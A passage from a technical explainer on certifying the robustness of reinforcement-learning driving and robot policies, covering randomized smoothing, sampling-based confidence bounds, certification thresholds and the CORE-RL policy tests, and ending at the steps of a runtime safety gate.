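One of the environments Wu and colleagues used for testing is Highway, a simple traffic simulator. The state is a 5 by 5 table with one row for the car itself and one for each of the closest other vehicles. Each row gives a vehicle's position, its speed and a marker that it exists. The policy can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or make no change. It earns more reward for driving fast, keeping to the rightmost lane and not crashing. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods over 10 episodes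 of up to 30 decisions each, with six noise levels from σ = 0.005 to 1.0.

No method was best at every noise level. CARRL, which calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value and picks the action with the best worst case, did best at low noise. SA-MDP, which penalises changes of action during training, kept its choices most consistent across a wide range of noise. Wu and colleagues plot the Highway radii as curves and rank the methods in words, without giving exact values. Even an exact radius would be hard to interpret, because the noise affects positions, speeds and the existence marker alike, so a radius of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a distance in metres.

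In the same study, the most robust method at σ = 1.0 reached a certified radius of 1.6 in Freeway, an arcade game about crossing a busy road. Spread evenly over the 100,800 colour values of a raw game frame, this is a change of about 0.005 per value, or little more than one brightness step. In Pong, another game in the study, the radius grew as the ball flew towards the agent's paddle, when each move mattered, and dropped when the ball left the screen. A low average radius may therefore reflect many idle moments rather than a dangerous policy.

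Speed is a serious problem for any use on the road. For the arcade games, 10,000 runs of the network took 2 to 9 seconds on a graphics processor, while the parking agent has 0.2 seconds for each decision. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of certificates. Under Wu and colleagues' rule for independent checks, if 30 certificates each hold with 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed probability that all are correct is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent.

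### CAMP and the reward of a whole episode

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, changed the training to increase the robustness that can be certified. In the CROP formula, the radius grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, so CAMP aims to widen that gap. It trains two networks side by side. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. The main network learns to copy the reference network's choices while a second training goal pushes its top two values apart. Applying that goal directly to a single network had inflated the Q-values and made training unstable.

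Their certificate concerns the return, the total reward of an episode, and not any single action. They run the policy through 10,000 noisy episodes and record how often the return reaches some level C. If this happens with probability at least p, then against an attacker who may add disturbances with a total length of b over the whole episode,

P(return ≥ C) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ).

This uses the same shifted noise cloud as the straight-boundary derivation, but for an entire episode instead of one input. If p is 95 percent and b equals σ, the guaranteed probability falls to 74 percent. The budget b is also stricter than it looks, because an attacker who spreads it evenly over 30 decisions can use only about 0.18b on each.

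In Highway, Wang and colleagues trained each policy for one million steps and certified it at five noise levels from σ = 0.4 to 2.0. At every level, CAMP achieved a higher certified return than both ordinary training with Gaussian noise and a method that randomises the network's weights. When they attacked the policies directly in 1,000 episodes, policies with ordinary noise training performed sharply worse at every attack budget from the smallest, 0.4, upwards. They report that CAMP policies trained with noise were unaffected. CAMP increased training time on a graphics processor from 7.00 to 13.78 hours. The paper's headline doubling of the certified return comes from a pole-balancing task, not Highway.

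In the pole-balancing results, the smallest gap between each policy's top two Q-values over 10,000 episodes was zero for the comparison methods. CAMP usually raised it, but never above about 0.0002. Even a policy trained for a large radius passes through states where almost any disturbance could change the action.

A policy can therefore have a certified return even if some of its individual actions have no certificate. In Highway, the return also combines speed, lane choice and crashes into one number, and its average can look good despite a few disastrous episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) addresses the problem with averages by certifying a quantity that also penalises variation between episodes. In simple control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training policies to avoid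 risk generally raised their certified bounds, especially against larger disturbances, but the bounds fell again when the policies became too cautious.

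## How is a robustness percentage established by sampling?

Sampling uses an experiment instead of a proof to estimate the share of disturbances at one scene that leave the network's action unchanged. A tester runs the network on randomly disturbed inputs and counts how often the action stays the same. This works for networks of any size and design because the tester only has to run them, but it does not rule out that an untested disturbance could change the action.

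### When no trial fails

Let p be the true share of disturbances that the decision withstands. The tester draws n disturbances independently, and the decision withstands all of them. The probability of this result is pⁿ. For a policy that misses the requirement, p is below τ, so it gets through all n trials with a probability below τⁿ. The test is strict enough if τⁿ is at most δ:

τⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln τ.

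The inequality changes direction because ln τ is negative. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 trials without a failure establish the 95 percent threshold with 95 percent confidence.

| Threshold τ | Trials at 95 percent confidence | Trials at 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
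| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 percent confidence, n is close to 3/(1 − τ), so cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more. The size of the input doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 trials are enough whether the input is a table of 25 numbers or a camera image with millions of pixels. The draws must be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one foggy drive share the same fog, so they count as far fewer than a thousand trials.

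The confidence level limits how often a policy below the threshold passes the test. It is not the probability that a policy that passes meets the threshold. Suppose a company tests 100 designs, of which ten never fail and 90 succeed 94.9 percent of the time, just under the 95 percent threshold. All ten good designs pass the 59 trials, and so do about four of the bad ones (90 × 0.949⁵⁹). Almost 30 percent of the designs that pass therefore miss the threshold, even though fewer than 5 percent of the bad designs pass.

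Repeating the test also weakens it. A policy that is exactly 95 percent robust passes 59 trials about 5 percent of the time, but if its developer can try 20 times, the chance of passing at least once is 63 percent. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies the zero-failure test to learned controllers for a pole-balancing cart and a small drone. When the test finds a failure, the developers add it to the training set, retrain the controller and restart the test with new draws. Restarting keeps the test separate from the training, but each round is another chance to pass by luck. A careful tester would therefore divide δ by the number of rounds.

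The same correction applies to a list of scenes. To be 95 percent confident that none of 100 scenes passes wrongly, the tester can set δ to 0.0005 for each, which raises the number of trials per scene from 59 to 149.

### When some trials fail

The zero-failure test rejects many good policies. One that withstands 99 percent of disturbances gets through 59 trials only 55 percent of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, handles tests with failures. If k of n trials fail, the lower bound p_L is the share at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

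Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · (1 − p_L)ⁱ · p_Lⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the sum reduces to p_Lⁿ = δ, the formula from the zero-failure test.

Suppose a decision to brake survives 98 of 100 disturbances. If the true share were p_L = 0.938, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures would be 0.0017, 0.0114 and 0.0369, which add up to 0.05. The test therefore establishes a share of 93.8 percent, so the decision misses a 95 percent threshold even though the observed share is 98 percent. Passing would take 124 trials with two failures, or 93 with one. The tester has to fix these numbers in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good amounts to repeating the test until it passes. A policy with a true share of 99 percent passes 87 percent of the time under the rule "at most two failures in 124", compared with 55 percent under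 "no failures in 59".

Many people would instead use the normal approximation from introductory statistics, which subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed share p̂:

p̂ − 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.98 − 1.645 × 0.014 = 0.957.

By this calculation, the same decision passes. The approximation assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but near 100 percent the distribution is lopsided because the number of failures can't fall below zero. It also estimates the spread from the observed failures, so a lucky test with few failures appears more precise than it is. With 100 trials and a 95 percent threshold, a policy whose true robustness is exactly 95 percent passes about 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. With no failures, the formula gives a lower bound of 100 percent, even after only five trials. Safety thresholds are nearly always close to 100 percent, so the exact bound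 should be the default.

### Failures too rare to find by counting

Simple counting requires many samples when failures are very rare. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multi-level splitting, which dates back to 1951 work on particle transmission. The method requires a score for how close each input comes to failure. In a braking scene, this could be the network's score for driving on minus its score for braking, which reaches zero when the decision changes.

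The method draws 10,000 disturbed inputs and keeps the 10 percent closest to failure. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from failure than the cut-off for the current selection. It then selects the closest 10 percent again and repeats the process. If six rounds each keep 10 percent, and 30 percent of the inputs in the next round are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. If the estimate drops below a preset minimum, the method stops and reports zero.

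Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network exactly and found that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Counting failures in 10 billion random draws took about three minutes per property and found none for eight of the 172. The zero-failure formula shows that failures make up less than about 3 in 10 billion of the inputs for those eight properties, but a verifier would still have had to reject them.

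The method works with any distribution that the tester can specify, though most of the experiments used uniform noise. It also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate. Webb and colleagues also trained a digit classifier to withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 rounds of training, its robustness to disturbances of 0.3 began to fall, so improving robustness at one disturbance size may reduce it at another.

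Splitting does not guarantee a confidence level for its estimate. It also relies on the score rising gradually towards a failure, so it could miss an isolated failure surrounded by inputs that look safe.

### Deciding yes or no

Checking a threshold requirement takes a reliable answer on whether the robust share is high enough, but not the exact share. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built PROVERO to provide this answer in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a tolerated failure share θ (equal to 1 − τ), a margin η and an error rate δ. If the true failure share is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, the tool returns "no" with at least that probability. There is no guarantee for failure shares between θ and θ + η.

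Baluta and colleagues calculate that directly estimating the failure share to within the margin takes over 55 million runs for θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO avoids most of these runs by trying easy tests first. If the true failure share is 0.3, the tool stops after 4,246 runs, which are enough to show that the share is well above 0.1. It needs about as many runs as the direct estimate only when the share is very close to the threshold. PROVERO divides δ among all the tests it may run, which prevents the repeated-testing problem.

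PROVERO needs only independent draws from any distribution the user chooses. Baluta and colleagues applied it with uniform noise to 38 image classifiers, five of them large photo classifiers, and it answered within the time limit for more than 95 percent of the inputs. ERAN, then a leading proof tool, timed out on all five large classifiers. On the smaller ones, it was inconclusive for over half the inputs once the disturbance size exceeded 0.05.

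PROVERO's answers are a little weaker than the threshold θ suggests. In one setting θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" reliably rules out only failure shares above 0.0011. By the zero-failure formula, 4,185 trials without a failure would support the same conclusion with the same confidence, while PROVERO used about 80,000 trials on average. The extra trials also let PROVERO answer "no" reliably, and answer "yes" despite some failures.

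Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) formally define the threshold requirement in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is ε-weakened robust at a point if more than 1 − ε of the surrounding region keeps the correct label, where ε is the tolerated share of failures, not the size of the disturbance. They prove that deciding this exactly is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems that involve deciding whether a majority of all possible cases have some property, and it contains every problem in NP. As in the NP-hardness proof, a network of ReLUs evaluates a logical formula, so deciding whether the network is robust in at least half the region means deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy the formula. Tolerating a few exceptions therefore doesn't make an exact answer easy to compute. Sampling avoids this difficulty by allowing a small chance of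 error and unreliable results when the share of the region that keeps the correct label is almost exactly at the threshold.

Huang and colleagues use a sampling test that can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a network that meets the requirement, which wastes a good design. A type II error is passing a network that doesn't. This is the dangerous error, so the test is designed to control it more strictly, though Huang and colleagues set both error rates to 0.001. They sampled noise uniformly from the region.

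The procedure relies on the normal approximation, with a minimum sample size of 9(1 − ε)/ε. Its formulas use p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial, where the approximation requires the square root of that variance, which looks like a mistake. With ε = 0.01 and an error rate of 0.001, the printed procedure draws 891 samples and allows seven failures, while the exact binomial calculation allows none. A network that fails on exactly 1 percent of disturbances would therefore pass about a third of the time instead of once in a thousand.

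The published shares are therefore probably somewhat too favourable, but this is unlikely to change the main pattern. For a small photo classifier, ERAN could usually prove robustness only for changes of less than two brightness steps out of 255. When Huang and colleagues tolerated failures on 0.1 percent of the disturbances, 70 percent of the images passed at a disturbance size of 18.49 steps. They also let the user accept several labels as correct. A self-driving car that mistakes another car for a truck will still avoid it, but it may not if it mistakes the other car for a plane. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be to count both braking and slowing down as safe.

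### Sampling inside a proof

The proof methods described earlier often fail because their bounds on the network's hidden nodes are too loose. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten them. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the disturbance set and records the lowest and highest values at each node. It then calculates the output bounds by linear relaxation, using these observed ranges instead of the looser calculated ones.

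Some unsampled input may push a node outside its observed range. A result by the statistician Samuel Wilks limits how often this happens. For one end of the range, the reasoning is the same as in the zero-failure test. After 299 samples, there is 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of further draws fall below the lowest value seen. Wilks's result doesn't limit how far below they fall, so Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to bound that distance.

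On classifiers of digits and small photographs, PT-LiRPA certified disturbances up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic verifier. They were also up to 2.26 times as large as those certified by randomized smoothing and up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by full worst-case proofs. PT-LiRPA also produced answers for some competition problems that the best proof tools had left unresolved. Its certificates are weaker than proofs because they hold with at least 99 percent confidence rather than certainty, so the comparisons with proof tools are not like for like.

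Marzari and colleagues stress that the method assumes no particular noise distribution, an advantage over PROVEN, which needs one. But the method still has to draw its samples from some distribution, and like any random test, it can miss a failure confined to a tiny part of the disturbance set.

### Tests on newer controllers and driving models

Curcio and colleagues apply the zero-failure test to whole runs instead of single decisions. Each trial draws a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and a controller passes if there is 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of such runs break a safety limit. For the drone, the range of starting states that passed was 224 times as large as the range that a mathematical proof covered. Four controllers from standard reinforcement learning methods failed the test, with violation rates between 2.55 and 54.05 percent.

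Passing the test didn't guarantee success elsewhere. One cart controller that had passed on the original, smaller range of starting states couldn't keep the real pole balanced. Two drone controllers at the same stage failed to complete their course in a more realistic simulator. The bound applies only to the simulator and the distribution used for sampling, and running more trials doesn't extend it to a different machine.

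Large driving models have made the choice of disturbances more urgent. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) says that the robustness of driving systems based on vision-language models, which process both images and text, is largely unexplored under real-world disturbances. Recent tests use very different disturbances. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores models' answers to questions about traffic scenes under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. *ICR-Drive* (2026) rewords the instructions given to a language-driven car and measures route failures and traffic violations in a simulator.

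In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured how disturbances changed the paths planned by Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains its plan in words. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once without disturbance and once under each of eight conditions. A path counted as shifted if it differed from the undisturbed one by more than 5 metres. This measure appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, in which case a shift of about 0.6 metres at every point would be enough.

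| Condition | Path shifted | Explanation changed | Increase in average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild random noise (σ = 10 of 255) | 18.8% | 18.1% | 0.01 m |
| Brightness cut to 40 percent | 51.7% | 39.0% | 0.05 m |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 33.8% | 0.09 m |
| Severe random noise (σ = 70 of 255) | 70.6% | 52.7% | 0.30 m |

The same model keeps its path in 81 percent of scenes under mild noise and in 48 percent in the dark. With almost 2,000 scenes, the sampling error is only one or two percentage points, so the percentage depends far more on the choice of disturbance than on the number of trials. A changed path is not necessarily worse. In the dark, half the paths shifted, but the average distance from the path actually driven (last column) barely grew. The percentages are shares of recorded scenes, and the model didn't control a car.

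### Does surviving random noise say anything about the worst case?

Webb and colleagues defend sampling by arguing that a full proof of robustness is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable" for most applications. Their example is a network that classifies objects in a car's path. The network will almost certainly have some counterexamples and be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Huang and colleagues add that provably safe regions are so small that a raindrop on the lens can push the input outside them. Marzari and colleagues point out that a single bad input rules out a proof for the whole disturbance set, whether that input is isolated or part of a large dangerous region.

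Random noise can miss failures that are easy to find deliberately. In the earlier example with 7,056 pixel values, changing each by 0.005 in the harmful direction flips the decision to brake. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, the chance that random changes of up to 0.005 flip it is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The decision would therefore pass a sampling test at any threshold anyone could check, even though an attacker who knows the weights could flip it in one attempt. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary.

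Sensor faults cause a related problem without any attacker. Independent pixel changes mostly cancel, so the average brightness of those 7,056 values typically moves by only about 0.00003. A test with such noise therefore includes practically no pictures that are darker overall, and can't reveal what happens when the camera's exposure fails. The results for Alpamayo R1 fit this, since it scored well under mild noise but not in darkness. However, severe random noise shifted even more paths than darkness did, so the results don't show that systematic faults are always worse than random ones.

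Defenders of sampling can reasonably reply that testers can sample sensor faults directly. The same formulas apply if the tester has a distribution of exposure errors, fog densities or smears on the lens. Proofs have the same limitation, since one that covers pixel changes of up to 0.005 also leaves out a picture at 40 percent brightness. It is still difficult to think of every fault and know how often each occurs.

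Their replies on attackers are less convincing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj left out attacks that use the network's internals because these are still largely confined to academic settings, whereas fog and glare occur in routine driving. That priority is reasonable, but they also cite work on attacks through altered traffic signs and false lidar signals, which don't require access to the car's software. Baluta and colleagues found that the disturbance size at which random failures become noticeable correlates with the size an attack needs, with average correlation coefficients of 0.86 and 0.84 for two attacks. This helps rank images by difficulty but doesn't provide a safe limit, and for one of the large photo classifiers the coefficients were only 0.58 and 0.49. Baluta and colleagues warn against confusing the two sizes.

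A requirement that covers attackers needs a separate worst-case proof, unless the policy uses randomized smoothing. If no tool can provide this proof, the best available evidence is a search with strong attacks, which may still miss a counterexample.

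## How does the threshold change which actions are certified?

A test certifies an action when the lower bound on its robustness percentage reaches the threshold. In an invented example, a policy chooses a different action in each of five scenes. For each scene, a tester runs the policy on 1,000 inputs with random noise and counts how often it chooses the same action. Each lower bound is a Clopper–Pearson bound, explained in the previous section, with 95 percent confidence.

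| Action | Decision held (of 1,000) | Lower bound | At 99% | At 95% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 999 | 99.5% | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Slow down | 985 | 97.7% | No | Certified | Certified |
| Speed up | 958 | 94.6% | No | No | Certified |
| Move left | 930 | 91.5% | No | No | Certified |
| Move right | 880 | 86.2% | No | No | No |

For the same policy, a 99 percent threshold certifies one action, 95 percent certifies two and 90 percent certifies four. The number changes only when the threshold crosses one of the five bounds. Thresholds of 95 and 97 percent certify the same two actions, but lowering the threshold from 95 to 94.5 percent adds speeding up.

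### Not certified does not always mean below the threshold

Speeding up misses the 95 percent threshold despite a measured share of 95.8 percent, because the lower bound is below 95 percent. The upper bound is 96.8 percent, so the true share could lie on either side of the threshold. If the decision held in 9,580 of 10,000 trials, the measured share would be the same, but the lower bound would rise to 95.45 percent and the action would pass. At that share, a little over 2,000 trials would be enough to pass.

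More trials are unlikely to get the action of moving left certified. Its upper bound is 94.3 percent, so the test has already shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the action falls short of the threshold. Only a better policy or a lower threshold would get it certified. A test report should therefore give both the lower and upper bounds, because "not certified" can mean that an action needs more testing or that it needs more training.

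### Certified sets are nested

An action is certified if its lower bound is at least the threshold. Any action certified at 99 percent is therefore also certified at 95 percent and 90 percent. Raising the threshold can remove actions from the certified set but never add any.

A tester can compare one bound with any number of thresholds without losing confidence, because "at least 97.7 percent" covers every lower figure. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which concerns language models, nests its thresholds in the same way but runs a separate test for each, so each test needs a stricter error rate. Even with a single bound, someone has to set the threshold before seeing the results. If a developer requires 97.5 percent after learning that slowing down reaches 97.7 percent, that action is certain to pass.

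Nesting also assumes that the scenes stay the same. In closed-loop driving, an early refusal can lead the car into different scenes later. *AutoAgent0* (2026) varied the threshold of a path checker on 34 simulated routes. The share of rejected decisions fell from 1.8 to 0.7 percent as the threshold rose from 0.01 to 0.40, then rose to 4.2 percent at 0.60. That threshold applies to the checker's score, not to a robustness percentage, but the result shows that a stricter threshold does not always lead to more refusals over a whole drive.

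### A higher threshold covers smaller disturbances

The threshold also limits how large a disturbance a certificate can cover. Suppose that the noise in the example is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that a fixed disturbance of length t, such as a constant sensor error, comes on top of it. By the shifted-noise argument behind randomized smoothing, the decision still holds for at least a share τ of the noise as long as

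t ≤ σ · [Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(τ)].

For slowing down, with L = 0.977, this allows a fixed error of 0.71σ at a 90 percent threshold and 0.35σ at 95 percent. At 99 percent it allows none, because the action fails even without the extra error. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes the same trade-off for classifiers, in which a higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but a smaller certified radius.

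Lowering the threshold slightly below 100 percent can considerably increase the size of the disturbances that can be certified. *PROVEN* (2018) compared two guarantees for a network that reads handwritten digits. When every disturbance had to be harmless, the largest certifiable change per pixel averaged 0.0258. When 99.99 percent of disturbances had to be harmless, it averaged 0.0373, about 45 percent more. However, the weaker guarantee allows up to one disturbance in 10,000 to be harmful, and an attacker would look for those disturbances.

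### Close decisions drop out first

If the boundary is straight, as in the derivation of randomized smoothing, each measured share corresponds to a distance from the boundary. The distance is 1.17σ for moving right, 1.48σ for moving left, 1.73σ for speeding up, 2.17σ for slowing down and 3.09σ for keeping the lane. A 95 percent threshold requires a distance of 1.64σ plus a margin for sampling error. Raising the threshold increases the required distance, so the decisions closest to a boundary lose certification first.

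The certified radius of Wu and colleagues is smallest near decision boundaries, where the policy rates two actions almost equally. A typical case is a lane change into a gap that is barely large enough, since staying in lane would be the better choice if the gap were slightly smaller.

Some evidence from real traffic fits this. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) presents a model that predicts whether drivers in recorded highway traffic will keep their lane or change it. When the model misclassifies a lane change, it usually predicts lane keeping and rarely a change to the other side. These errors occur mainly while the manoeuvre is still developing. But they are errors in predicting other drivers on undisturbed data, so they don't show how a driving policy behaves under noise.

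A low robustness percentage near a decision boundary is not very harmful if the actions on both sides are safe. This is a reason to require that the action stay safe rather than stay the same. A developer could also set different thresholds for different actions.

### Testing several actions at once

Testing five actions requires the same Bonferroni correction as testing a list of scenes. The correction reduces the permitted error rate for each action to 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the five lower bounds fall to 99.3, 97.3, 94.1, 90.9 and 85.4 percent.

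The correction changes none of the verdicts at 99, 95 or 90 percent. At a threshold of 91 percent, moving left would pass without the correction and fail with it. With 1,000 scenes instead of five, the bound for keeping the lane would fall to 98.8 percent, and it would lose its 99 percent certificate. Slowing down would still pass at 95 percent, with a bound of 96.4 percent. Testing many actions therefore mainly affects those that passed narrowly. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the same problem when several agents act in one state, by testing each agent's action separately and then correcting the results together.

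### CORE-RL: a 95 percent threshold for whole policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies a 95 percent threshold to learned policies. It considers a buyer who can't inspect a vendor's policy and can only send it observations and see which actions it returns. Its test certifies whole policies, not single actions, and has been tried in simulation but not yet in a real deployment.

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that count progress and safety costs separately. In two of them, a robot called Point or Car has to reach a series of goals. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes an older version of these tasks, in which hazards are placed randomly, often on the way to the goal, and touching one adds to the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe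 Exploration* (2026) describes Car as a small robot with two driven wheels and a free-turning rear wheel. In the third, a four-legged robot called Ant has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

GS and colleagues used four algorithms to train policies for each task. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that limit how much each update can change the policy. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for safety costs and adjust its weight during training to keep the average cost per episode below 25. They trained only one policy for each of the twelve combinations of task and algorithm, so the results describe those twelve policies and are weak evidence about the algorithms.

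They then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes without added noise and another 10,000 in each noise setting. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting both kinds of failure prevents a policy from appearing safe by ending every episode immediately. A policy passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 0.05, so the threshold applies to the share of episodes without failure. The confidence level is 90 percent, with a Bonferroni correction across the noise settings.

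Without added noise, two of the twelve policies pass. Comparing the same upper bounds with other limits gives the following picture.

| Threshold | Policies that pass | Added at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | None |
| 98% | 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian on Ant |
| 95% | 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian on Point |
| 90% | 4 | TRPO-Lagrangian on Car, PPO-Lagrangian on Point |
| 85% | 7 | PPO and TRPO on Point, PPO-Lagrangian on Car |

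Here too, any policy certified at a higher threshold is also certified at a lower one. But two of the policies are so close to a threshold that details of the test determine whether they are certified.

TRPO-Lagrangian on Car failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes, or 4.60 percent. The upper bound on its failure rate is 5.10 percent after correcting for nine noise settings, so it misses the 95 percent threshold. Without the correction, the bound would be about 4.88 percent and the policy would pass. GS and colleagues also use the same 460 failures in groups of 12 and 15 settings, where the bound rises to 5.13 and 5.14 percent. The correction is right for a buyer who wants a guarantee that covers all the settings together, but a buyer who planned from the start to test only the noise-free case wouldn't need it and could accept the same policy.

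TRPO-Lagrangian on Ant comes similarly close to the 99 percent threshold. It failed 81 times in the main test, which gives an upper bound of 1.04 percent on its failure rate. In a second noise-free run for another experiment, it failed 76 times, which gives a bound of 0.98 percent. If GS and colleagues had reported the second run in the first row of the table, the "0" there would have been a "1".

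### When added noise appears to help

The Car policy that fails without noise passes when GS and colleagues add slight Gaussian noise to its actions. Its failure rate is 4.44 percent with noise of size 0.05 and 4.35 percent with 0.10. The noise probably doesn't make the robot safer here, since differences this small can easily arise by chance in 10,000 episodes. Across the noise tests, a result with 449 failures passes and one with 451 fails. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.6 percent would pass any one of these tests about a third of the time, so we should expect it to pass some and fail others.

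GS and colleagues define a policy's operational design domain as the noise settings in which it passes. Taken literally, this definition means that, on the Gaussian results, the robot would qualify for use with noisy motors but not with perfect ones. A buyer would do better to treat all the settings near the threshold as undecided and run more episodes.

The effect of delay is harder to attribute to chance. In GS and colleagues' detailed results, this policy passes in seven of nine settings with a delay and in none of the three without one, although they write that it is unreliable when its actions take effect late. With a delay of five time steps, its failure rate drops to between 4.0 and 4.2 percent. Its average reward also falls, from about 23 to 19, so the failure rate may drop because the delayed robot makes less progress and meets fewer hazards.

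Noise in the observations has a much larger effect. With Gaussian noise scaled to 5 percent of each reading's range, policies trained with the same method fail in 74 percent of episodes on Car, 39 percent on Point and 92 percent on Ant. At these failure rates, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 90, 95 or 99 percent.

GS and colleagues also vary the failure limit, testing 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent, but they apply each limit to the average of the nine upper bounds in a group of noise settings. For TRPO-Lagrangian on Ant under small bounded disturbances, the average is 3.2 percent, which passes at the 5 percent limit, although the bounds in two of the nine settings, 5.1 and 6.9 percent, exceed that limit. Passing on the average limits the failure rate over an equal mixture of the nine settings but does not certify the policy in each one.

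### Moving the verdict without moving the threshold

The definition of failure affects the results at least as much as the threshold does. At the 95 percent threshold, nine of the twelve policies would pass if only unfinished tasks counted as failures, and five would pass if only safety violations counted. When both count, two pass. PPO on Car, for example, completed the task in every episode but exceeded the safety budget in almost 20 percent of them.

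The size of the safety budget matters just as much. GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian results with budgets from 25 to 1,500. The upper bounds on the failure probability under the small bounded disturbances, averaged over nine settings, were as follows.

| Safety budget | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
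| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

All three averages are far above the 5 percent limit with a budget of 50 and below it with a budget of 250. The training limit of 25 applied to the average cost over many episodes, whereas the test budget applies to each episode separately. A policy can keep its average near 25 and still exceed 25 in many episodes, which is why a test at the training limit would reject all three policies. This doesn't explain why 100 is the right budget. GS and colleagues leave that choice to the client, who would need to know how much harm one unit of cost represents. Without this information, it is hard to interpret what "95 percent reliable" means for a policy.

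A larger budget doesn't prevent failures caused by unfinished tasks. Under Gaussian noise, most of the failures for Car are unfinished tasks, so raising the budget from 100 to 1,500 lowers the average bound only from 55.0 to 51.5 percent.

The closer a policy's failure rate is to the limit, the more episodes it needs to pass. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure limit of 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 episodes if none fail, 105 if two fail, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. These figures are for a single setting, without a correction. With the correction for nine settings, the Car policy would need about 15,500 episodes to pass at its measured failure rate of 4.6 percent.

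To save effort, they suggest starting with a small sample and adding episodes only while a pass still seems possible. Giving up early on a failing policy does no harm, but calculating the bound after each batch and stopping at the first pass raises the risk of wrongly certifying a policy. Suppose a policy fails exactly 5 percent of the time, and a tester checks it after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes, allowing zero, one, two and three failures respectively. The policy passes at one of these checks about 20 percent of the time, instead of the intended 10 percent.

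*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) avoids this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated confidence, however long the test runs. A tester can build one by checking the results each time the sample doubles and giving each check a share of the error rate. The tester can then stop at the first pass, or continue with a policy like the one on Car, without weakening the certificate.

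## What does the vehicle do when an action is not certified?

A certificate obtained before release covers only the scenes that the tester chose. To judge new decisions on the road, a vehicle can use a runtime gate, which is software placed between the policy and the brakes, throttle and steering. For each decision, the gate works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A checker gives the action a score.
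3. The gate compares the score with a threshold and accepts or refuses the action.
4. After a refusal, the vehicle takes another action that passes or, if there is none, carries out a fallback such as braking in its lane.

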